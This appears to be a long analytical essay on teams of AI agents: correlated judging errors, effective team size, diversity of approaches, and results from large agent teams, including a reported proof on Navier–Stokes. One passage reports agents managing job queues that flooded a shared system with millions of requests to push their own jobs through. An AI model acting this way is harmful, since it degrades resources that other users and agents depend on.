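Better models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other.

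Mixing models from different makers helps by varying amounts. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 setups of AI judges to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

| Group | r | Number | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Different small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
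| Judges from several model families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Models from seven makers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five weaker models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 11 | 3.8 |

The last row shows that weaker models can add independence because they make different mistakes. But the mixed group's majority was right less often than that of the three leading models alone, 91.5 percent of the time compared with 93.3 percent. An owner who wants reliable judgments therefore has to weigh independence against quality. Models from other makers are far from fully independent judges, but they are more independent than further copies, so rival projects have some value for second opinions.

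### A law for effective team size

In Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the same two researchers asked how the effective number changes as a team grows and its members talk. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. The formula above treats r as fixed. Theirs lets the correlation change with team size N:

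correlation = c / N^β

effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)/N^β)

The constant c sets how correlated the agents' answers are, and β sets how fast that correlation fades as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation never fades and the effective number can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but ever more slowly. With β = 0.25, a large team has to become 16 times larger to double its effective number. The effective number grows in proportion to the team only if β is 1 or more.

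The researchers fitted the law to teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of models with 7 to 32 billion weights, that answered a question and then revised their answers twice. When agents debated difficult multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and β was 0 for Qwen2.5-7B, so no number of copies could count as more than 1.2. Math problems with open-ended answers allowed more variety, and thirty agents that only reconsidered their own answers counted as about six, while thirty that debated counted as 1.8. But much of that variety consisted of different wrong answers. When the researchers considered only whether answers were right or wrong, there was a limit to how many agents any kind of team could count as.

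Three to five agents were enough to reach the ceiling on tasks that one agent usually got right, and about ten on harder ones. The tests of possible remedies were mostly discouraging:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Debate | No significant gain in accuracy over agents reconsidering their own answers, at 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent |
| Reading answers to unrelated questions, as a placebo | On math, about the same effective number as reconsidering alone |
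| Showing each agent fewer colleagues' answers | Little lasting benefit, because more rounds of discussion made up for it |
| Mixing three model families | Ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on multiple-choice questions and from 1.7 to 2.9 on math |

Reconsidering raised accuracy on the math problems from about 10 percent to 28 percent, and debating agents reached 26 percent. The larger model had a lower ceiling than the smaller one from the same family, which suggests that better models alone won't fix this. But the agents had no tools, separate roles or way to check an answer, so the results apply only to groups that rely on opinion.

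### Where shared errors hurt research

Peer review by copies is the clearest case. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of flawed results. Three independent reviewers would all miss a flaw 2.7 percent of the time. If the three instead reach a common verdict nine times in ten and judge separately otherwise (r = 0.9), they all miss it 27 percent of the time. Seven more reviewers would lower this by less than half a percentage point.

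Unanimous approval is therefore weak evidence of quality. In the Ringelmann study, teams of thirty debated graduate-level science questions and agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 48 percent of them. Copies may also reject good work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, they overrated weaker models, which often made the same mistakes as the reference model, and underrated stronger ones. Similarly, a copy would tend to reject a correct result that contradicts a mistaken belief in its weights.

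A project also has to choose which of its many results to believe. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of picking one. One method used a panel made up of Qwen and three models from other makers. Each panel member solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the panel's most common answer decided which solution to pick.

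| Way of choosing | Competition math (30 problems) | Graduate science (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores its own solutions | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Most common of the 12 answers | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Most common answer of the panel | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 56.7% | 53.0% |

In mathematics, the panel chose as well as possible because different models tended to give different wrong answers. On the science questions, it did little better than a vote among the 12 answers because the models shared misconceptions more often. All four gave the same wrong answer on 3 percent of the science questions.

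The most damaging shared error could be an unnoticed flaw in something every copy uses, such as a subtle mistake in the program that scores a project's experiments. If each of a thousand copies had an independent 1 percent chance of noticing the mistake, at least one would almost certainly notice it. But if the mistake looks correct to any model with their weights, none will, and every later experiment will build on wrong scores. Human staff use shared programs too, but a new employee trained elsewhere may ask why the scores look odd.

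### When one correct attempt is enough

Shared errors matter much less when something other than the copies' opinion can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a test suite, an experiment or a proof checker, which is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The project then needs only one correct attempt, and the others can be wrong in any way they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

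1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, a thousand attempts almost always include a success, while a majority vote would almost always fail. Copies still fail together on problems where that chance is zero, and checking their answers can't help with those.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so a reliable way to recognize the right answer would have recovered almost everything the vote lost. Part of that 98.4 percent is luck, since with 15 models some will guess right on a multiple-choice question.

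Copies can do part of the checking themselves, because finding a mistake in a written argument is a different task from producing one. Lattimer and colleagues gave 23 very hard mathematical problems to agents running GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35 percent of them, and a team of four solved 57 percent. A system that explored alternative approaches and had a team check each promising answer solved 78 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking from that of exploring, and the problem set is small.

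A check has to be independent of the copies' misconceptions to catch the errors they cause. If a copy misunderstands what a program should do and then writes the tests, the program can pass them all and still be wrong. Carlini's agents could rely on GCC as a check because people had written it long before.

### How much of AI research has such checks

Nobody seems to have measured this, but some kinds of work clearly do better than others. Engineers who speed up a piece of code can compare its output with the original's and time both. A researcher with a new training method can use it to train a small model and see whether the error on unseen text falls. Much of everyday AI research can be checked in these ways.

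Repeating an experiment removes noise, but asking more copies for their opinion doesn't remove a misconception they all share. Suppose a thousand copies each test a different idea, ten of the ideas work, and a useless idea has a 5 percent chance of passing. About 50 useless ideas pass along with the good ones. Repeating the test on everything that passed leaves two or three useless ideas, because luck in the second experiment doesn't depend on luck in the first or on the copies' weights. The repeated tests use computing power that could have gone to new ideas.

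The answers to other questions are slow or expensive to check. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a project can afford few full-scale training runs to find out. A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has become more useful, since the benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Deciding which line of research should get the next month's computing power means judging experiments that nobody has run. On such questions, agreement among the thousand copies may be little better evidence than one copy's opinion, at least until results come in.

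## Similar ideas: when copies search the same places

A proof checker can pick out the one correct attempt among a thousand, but only if some copy made that attempt. Copies with the same weights tend to think of the same approaches first, which narrows the range of work they produce. This holds a project back even when it can judge every result perfectly, so it is a separate problem from correlated errors, which make a group worse at judging its work.

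### Counting the approaches that agents try

Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, and each of 30 agents picks one without knowing what the others picked. If an agent picks a particular approach with probability q, at least one of n agents picks it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

Adding this up over the ten approaches gives the number the group can expect to try. If agents pick at random, q is 0.1 for every approach, and the group tries about 9.6 of the ten. Now suppose every agent picks the same favorite with probability 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. Somebody will almost certainly try the favorite, but each of the others has only a 28 percent chance of being tried. The group then tries about 3.6 approaches, and typically 27 of the 30 agents try the favorite.

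| Agents | No favorite | Favorite picked 60% of the time | Favorite picked 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| 300 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

With the stronger favorite, about 270 agents cover as much ground as 30 that pick at random. A project with enough copies can therefore make up for a shared preference, as long as each approach has a reasonable chance of occurring to a copy. If an approach occurs to only one copy in a million, probably none of a thousand copies will try it.

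Crowding around a favorite approach can make sense, because a hard approach may need many attempts. Suppose only one of the ten approaches works. The favorite has a 50 percent chance of being the right one, and the other nine split the remaining 50 percent equally. An agent using the right approach succeeds 20 percent of the time.

| How the 30 agents divide | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
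| Three agents on each approach | 49% |
| Each agent picks the favorite with probability 0.9 | 53% |
| 12 agents on the favorite and two on each of the others | 65% |

The crowd does slightly better than an even spread, but a deliberate split does better than both. A lead agent can split the work by assigning approaches to its helpers. But it can only assign approaches it thinks of, and if it has the same weights as its helpers, it may overlook the same ones they would.

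### Choices that copies make without guidance

Several of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments show how alike copies can be. In an early version of its game-building test, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

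Anthropic also asked a group of agents to work together, with each agent building something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Copies that make the same choices can also overload the resources they share. When Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

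Anthropic chose these cases because they illustrate its point, so we can't infer from them how often copies make the same choice. A shared branch name is harmless, but if copies picked research approaches as unevenly as these agents picked a name, with 60 percent choosing the most common option, 30 copies would try about 7.7 of ten approaches. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and come from different makers, though still much less than among people. Copies inside one project would have fewer of those differences.

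### Long runs that settle into one approach

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so identical copies diverge as they work. In *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), eight copies of one agent started from the same state and worked separately on a programming-contest problem, repeatedly submitting programs to try to improve their scores. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps stayed wide even after the copies had used much more computing power.

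To compare the approaches, the researchers had a model describe what each program did, then judge which of two descriptions was closer to a third. They used these judgments to draw a map that places similar programs close together. The eight runs fell into five clusters, which the researchers call idea basins, and each run tended to stay in one region. The number of clusters depends partly on where one draws the boundaries. On the five tasks mapped, the maps agreed with 85 percent of the judgments that were not used to draw them, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

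The copies did try different approaches, but each stuck to its own, and some spent most of their budget refining a poor one. To fix this, the researchers alternate between one agent and four. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6 percent of the budget, and the one with the best score continues alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, four new agents receive copies of its files but not its chat history. Each works for about 6 percent of the budget, and the best one continues.

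Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks with equal budgets, and rescaled the scores so that results on different tasks could be averaged. The method averaged 0.78. A single agent that worked without interruption averaged 0.47, and the best of four agents with a quarter of the budget each averaged 0.54. They also tested the two parts of the method separately on 11 of the tasks:

| Method | Average score |
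|---|---|
| One uninterrupted agent | 0.45 |
| Clearing the chat history | 0.55 |
| Branching into four agents | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

Clearing the history doesn't change the weights, so an agent's record of its own reasoning must be part of what keeps it in a basin. The files also help keep it there. In one run on a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents stayed with the old approach. The fourth switched, and its first program moved 43 times as far on the map as a typical step. That run finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median single agent.

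This is another reason to be careful about forking an agent's whole context, since the copy inherits the agent's line of thought along with its knowledge. The uninterrupted agents did better on average on only one of the 13 tasks, which involved code-breaking. But the method needs a reliable score to choose which agent continues, and all 13 tasks had one.

Cai and colleagues also measured when copies differ most. They gave copies of three small models logic puzzles of adjustable size, in which the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible at once. The copies scored about the same as one another when a puzzle was easy or hopeless. Their scores varied most when they got about halfway from random guessing to the result of a strong conventional program. The researchers therefore expect stronger models to keep varying on research problems, which tend to be at the limit of what a model can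 do. But the variation in scores doesn't show that the copies took different approaches, because copies can get different scores with the same one.

### Organizing agents to spread out

In mathematics, Lattimer and colleagues found that a simple group of agents also settles into one line of reasoning and stays there. They connect this with groupthink, the tendency of close human groups to agree before seriously examining the alternatives. Agents that work separately don't influence each other, but they can't build on each other's partial results.

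In the first phase of their system for writing proofs, agents explore alternatives to the line of reasoning the group would otherwise follow. When an agent reaches a promising answer, a team checks it, and the search doesn't end just because the agents like the answer. The system solved five more of the 23 hard problems described earlier than a team of four did, and ten more than independent agents did. Luck could explain some of the lead over the team, but it is much less likely to explain the lead over independent agents.

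Separate teams don't always help. On another benchmark, ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as several teams. Which structure scored higher depended on the task, and the difference was as much as 13 points.

A prompt in a mathematics paper, *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), spells out a phased search in more detail. The paper is about a method for finding the lowest point of a function, and the prompt tells a lead agent how to direct up to 64 others:

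1. Start with a varied set of approaches, and don't tell most agents which one currently looks best.
2. Keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea instead of wording.
3. If many agents gather around one idea, move some of them to neglected ones. Assign more agents to the crowded idea only if somebody proposes a substantially new way to pursue it.
4. Require concrete results, such as intermediate theorems, equations or counterexamples.
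5. Share ideas between agents only after they have developed them far enough to expose their strengths and gaps.
6. Combine and challenge the results, then start another round, even if all the current approaches have failed.

The order matters because agents that hear about an attractive idea on the first day may never develop their own. We can't know from a single paper how much the instructions helped.

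*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It warns that if most agents develop versions of the same idea, an uncommon approach may vanish before anyone has explored it properly. It suggests grouping similar approaches, developing each group separately and comparing them later. In preliminary, unsystematic runs, this seemed to preserve useful minority approaches. OpenAI has also kept agents apart by giving groups different variants of a problem.

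### An Einstein and a Bohr

All these methods spread out agents that would otherwise think alike. Trammell instead considers researchers who differ from one another. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, he writes, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein never accepted that chance was fundamental to the theory, and a hundred Einsteins could have agreed on his objections with no one to answer them. Bohr defended the theory and had to sharpen his account of it to answer Einstein.

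Trammell calls today's lack of variety a severe limitation but doesn't think it is permanent. Neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so he expects developers who invest in further training will eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than human ones. Whether they would choose to do so depends on how much variety helps and what it costs.

### Ways to make copies differ

The easiest way to make copies search different places is to give them different instructions. In *Colombo* (2026), a system for research on optimization, one agent develops proofs, another looks for counterexamples, a third runs experiments, and a fourth searches the literature for techniques that might apply. This guarantees that some agent tries to refute a claim even if every copy would otherwise try to prove it.

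Different instructions don't guarantee better results, however. As the last section described, telling copies to use different strategies did not improve their votes on competition mathematics. *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) compared two groups on 4,130 forecasts. The varied agents did better on nine of the 14 nights, which would happen by luck about one time in five if the groups were equally good. Their average squared error was 0.0225, compared with 0.0275 for the clones. But always giving the same forecast did as well as either group, because Jozefiak had given the agents a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15. The agents with different roles did reason differently, but neither group showed any skill. This was one person's experiment, and it is better evidence of how difficult such tests are than of whether variety helps.

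Giving copies different contexts has clearer benefits. In Cai and colleagues' test, clearing the chat history raised scores without any change to the model. Assigning agents to search different places also works. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, agents assigned this way found some that a larger team had missed.

Further training (fine-tuning), the method Trammell relies on, would change the copies more deeply. But copies with different weights can't easily share training updates or internal states, so an owner would have to decide how much easy coordination to give up for each gain in variety.

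Using models from different makers has given mixed results. In the Ringelmann study, combining three model families raised a team's effective number by only about one agent. *STAR-PólyaMath* describes a system in which one agent remembers earlier attempts and can order the others to abandon an unproductive line. The system scored 93.75 percent on a set of very hard competition problems, while GPT-5.5, the strongest alternative tested, scored 80.21 percent. Tests that removed parts of the system or mixed in other models showed that the gains came from its organization rather than from variety among models.

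Teams did better in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026). Agents of differing ability learned from a few practice problems how to divide roles and when to challenge each other, then worked on five mathematics and physics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Strongest member with as much computing power as the team | 58.7% |
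| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team | 66.7% |

A perfect choice among the members' answers is right whenever any member is right alone. To do better than that, the team must have used discussion to solve some problems that no member had solved. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained most where members could recognize correct reasoning once somebody had produced it (a rank correlation of 0.90).

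Variety might also come from inside one model. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) cites research in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced debates between several perspectives in their written reasoning, and became more accurate when the researchers encouraged this. The paper concludes that more powerful AI will come from many interacting minds, including human ones, rather than from a single giant one. The finding about debates supports only part of that conclusion, because if one set of weights can produce useful disagreement with itself, a group of copies may need less outside variety than the paper suggests.

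Unusual topics may also be harder for AI. Zampa (2026), a working paper from the Geneva Graduate Institute, reports that autonomous research agents do better in areas that the existing literature covers densely. Papers by people showed no comparable pattern, so the judges' tastes probably don't fully explain the result. If models are weaker where there is less literature to draw on, a project that pushes its copies into neglected areas would get more varied work, but of lower average quality.

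### Hong and Page's argument for diversity

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a formal argument that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. In their simulation, 2,000 points around a circle each have a random value between 0 and 100, and problem solvers look for a high one. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when it can't find one. The members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

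Groups of ten solvers picked at random scored about two points higher on average than groups of the ten solvers that did best alone. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. A random group more often included a solver whose steps reached a better one.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes solvers agree on which of two solutions is better and never move to a worse one. It also assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, but that for every other solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it. If the pool is large enough, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so ten of them get stuck wherever one does. A sufficiently large random group can keep improving until it reaches the best solution.

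A project that runs thousands of instances of its strongest model looks much like the losing group in the theorem. But the theorem's solvers are deterministic, so a second copy adds nothing. Cai and colleagues' copies settled in different basins and got different scores, so a group of AI copies has some of the variety that the theorem rules out for identical solvers. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognizes an improvement. That isn't always true in research, and Zou's results suggest that variety helps less when group members can't recognize one.

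In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has little content because it assumes that the random group can always improve and the clones can't, which is nearly its conclusion. She also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity interpretation in 2019.

Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues raised a more practical objection the same year. In the original simulation, every point has an unrelated random value, so a solver that does well on one circle has no particular advantage on the next. When they gave nearby points similar values, skill carried over from one circle to another, and groups of the best solvers could beat random groups. An AI model that does well across many research problems resembles these skilled solvers more than the lucky ones in the original simulation. Copies of it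 are most likely to lose to a varied group on problems where past success is a poor guide to what will work next.

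## How large agent teams have performed

The costs and benefits of copying all act at once in a working team, so the only way to tell which are larger is to compare whole teams with agents working separately.

### Teams that share measured progress

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, made such comparisons with teams of three to five agents. Each team ran on one model, and its members had the same instructions, no assigned roles and no leader. They kept a shared log of findings, a record of failed approaches and a list of scores. Each agent had to claim an approach nobody else had claimed. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then had to keep one variation of its own.

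The main test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules, the goal and what each control does by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games and limited the number of moves each agent could make per level. A team or a group of independent agents solved a game if at least one member cleared every level.

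| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by a communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Games solved by as many independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

A team of three therefore performed as well as 4.3 times as many independent agents, and a team of five as well as 6.6 times as many. Park and colleagues think this suggests that the advantage grows with team size, but that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

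Two team sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the figure of 33 depends on very few successes. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, including FT09 in every trial and LP85 in 65 percent of trials. None of the 64 agents working alone solved LP85, so a large independent group could match the team only by doing better on the other two games. Only one of the 64 solved each of those games. If two had, about 21 independent agents would have matched the team, instead of 33.

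The LP85 results are stronger evidence that communication helped. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves cleared each level in at most 10 percent of trials, so the team's advantage did not come from having more moves in total. But five agents sharing one agent's allowance of moves did worse than one agent alone. Independent agents were also ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, because the teams first had to put effort into coordination.

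The second task was to write a program that packs shapes made of small squares into the smallest possible rectangle. A score of 1 would mean no wasted space. Twenty teams of three and 60 single agents, all running Sonnet 4.6, had three hours each, so both groups had the same total working time. The best team scored 0.945, the best single agent scored 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894.

The winning team's agents built on one another's ideas, according to its log. One agent proposed putting each piece where it would touch the largest number of occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely changed the score. A second agent, working from the first agent's message without reading its code, wrote a version fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. A third then changed the rule to also count contact with the walls of the rectangle.

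Single agents given up to 72 hours still scored below teams of four. The single agents leveled off at 0.891 with Sonnet 4.6 and 0.893 with Opus 4.6, while the teams reached 0.910 and 0.922. These scores come from the best runs, and there were only two long team runs per model, so they don't show what a typical team would achieve.

The third task was closer to ordinary AI research. Agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together wrote one of 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for about the first hour. Late in the run, an agent whose version had fallen behind the leader combined it with a teammate's design instead of dropping it, which produced a new best.

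### Why sharing can beat separate attempts

Independent agents succeed only if one of them makes every necessary discovery, whereas a team can succeed with different members making different discoveries. Suppose a job takes two discoveries. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, and agent B would need five and then one. Working separately, each finishes in six hours. If they share each discovery immediately, they finish in two.

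Park and colleagues write this as a general rule. If Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs for step j, and there are m steps, then

independent agents' time = the smallest total Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ for any agent i

team's time = (smallest Xᵢ₁) + (smallest Xᵢ₂) + … + (smallest Xᵢₘ)

The team can never take longer than the independent agents. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take an agent one day on average, and that an agent's chance of success in the next hour is the same however long it has already searched. After four days, five agents that share every success have a 99.5 percent chance of having finished, compared with a 4 percent chance that at least one of five independent agents has. If the team's members think so much alike that they amount to only two separate searchers, the team's chance falls to 28 percent.

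Extra agents can shorten a chain of dependent steps when each step is a search, because once one agent succeeds, all the others can move on. This qualifies the lesson of Amdahl's law, which treats such a chain as work that extra agents can't shorten. That lesson still holds for steps that take a fixed time, such as waiting for a long experiment to run.

The model assumes that agents recognize improvements and can share them at no cost. Park and colleagues tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The first assumption was doubtful there because the official grader runs only after an agent has finished, and the checks available during the work are often incomplete. One Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5 percent of the tasks, and a team of two solved 60.7 percent. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4 percent of the tasks.

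The independent pair had the advantage of submitting two solutions to the team's one, and with so few trials the small gap between them could be chance. But the team's large advantage on the other tasks disappeared here, even though the model and the method of communication were the same as in the puzzle games.

### Teams whose members only talk

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to groups of one to eight agents running the same model. The agents spoke in turn, and each read everything said before it. After three rounds, the first agent wrote the group's answer. Groups of small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, became less accurate as agents were added. With larger models, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell.

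On abstract algebra, for example, groups running Qwen2.5-72B were right 60.8 percent of the time with two agents, 72.5 percent with four and 64.7 percent with eight. Longer contexts can't explain the fall, because in this test the researchers added filler text so that groups of every size read the same amount. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern in a different system, where the agents debated more freely. Its accuracy peaked at 75 percent with four and five agents and dropped to 50 percent with six.

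These numbers are noisy. Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and asked each three times, so going from two agents to four produced six more correct answers out of 51, and going from four to eight produced four fewer. The same rise and fall appeared in several subjects and with both families of models, which makes the pattern more credible, but the exact size of the best group is unreliable.

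The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Park and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Games, packing and compression, with scores during the work | Mostly questions to answer from memory, with no feedback |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol | Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, from 2024 |
| Communication | Shared files and a log of measured results | Everyone reads the whole conversation |
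| Team size | 3 to 5 | 1 to 8 |
| Comparison | Best of as many independent agents | One agent |

The lack of feedback probably explains much of the difference. An agent answering an algebra question can't test another agent's claim against a score, so a persuasive mistake can spread as easily as a correct argument. The Terminal-Bench result supports this explanation. But stronger models might also have done better on Li's questions, and neither study varied the model and the feedback separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

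Performance also depends on how agents are connected. Li and colleagues cite an earlier system, MacNet, in which agents pass information only to their neighbors in a network. As it grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, its performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then leveling off. Limiting who reads what may therefore prevent the decline, though the gains may still level off.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

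The largest public case comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, a question that carried a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

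OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work proceeded:

1. On September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open ones and a few easier problems. They ran on an internal model whose training had begun only on August 28.
2. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could talk to each other, and gave the groups different versions of each problem. Some tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
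3. One group solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.
5. After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

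That group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in the proof-checking language Lean and verify it.

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the same time | nearly 100 | about 10,000 |
| Time | about 50 hours | about 88 hours |
| Most agent-hours this allows | 5,000 | 880,000 |
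| Starting point | Existing literature | Existing literature and the Euler solution |

The work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents had done all of it, each would have sent 270 messages, about three an hour, and written 13 million tokens. Even at 100 tokens each, the messages would fill a million-token context 270 times, so no agent can have followed more than a small part of the discussion.

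Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would come to $6.5 million.

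The run shows that thousands of agents can work on one problem for days and produce a major result. How much the number of agents mattered is unclear, because OpenAI reported no attempt on Navier–Stokes with the same model and fewer agents. The groups of agents varied in size, but OpenAI did not publish how size related to progress. The Euler run can't serve as a comparison, because it was on a different and easier problem, and its solution then helped with the harder one.

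The new model could account for much of the success. OpenAI called it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. People also chose which problem to concentrate on and when to share insights between groups, and adding more agents would not have made those choices for them.

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, but it required an outside force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on their work, so the agents completed a strategy that people had mostly worked out.

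A much smaller team did so too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year with several AI models. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force and an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this and said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently by different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

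OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, that would be another reason not to credit the result to the number of agents.

### Do extra agents add speed or ability?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam distinguishes speed, which is solving many problems sooner, from intelligence, which is solving harder ones. He writes that more agents clearly help with speed, but that on harder problems the gains "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate".

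Naam's main evidence is a pair of charts, one running to 100 agents and the other to a billion. They compare measured gains from adding agents with the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. To make the curves comparable, he counts each curve's gain from one to ten agents as one unit. The measured curves flatten while the assumed ones keep climbing, and at a billion agents they are orders of magnitude apart.

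The result of such a comparison depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The table applies Naam's unit to four simple shapes, which are illustrations rather than his data.

| If the benefit grows with | Gain at 10 agents | Gain at 100 | Gain at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of agents | 1 | 11 | 111 million |
| Its square root | 1 | 4.2 | 14,600 |
| Its logarithm | 1 | 2 | 9 |
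| The effective number of copies, with r = 0.3 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.37 |

Naam's unit doesn't show how large the first gain was. The gain from a team of ten counts as one unit whether the team solves five times as many problems as one agent or only 1 percent more. His estimate for a billion agents is also an extrapolation, since even the Navier–Stokes group was 100,000 times smaller. Naam acknowledges there is less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his estimates.

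Several results support Naam's view. Li's groups performed worse beyond a certain size, Kim and colleagues measured diminishing gains from adding helpers, and the effective number of agents in the Ringelmann study soon leveled off. In all of these tests, agents had a small budget or got little or no feedback on their progress.

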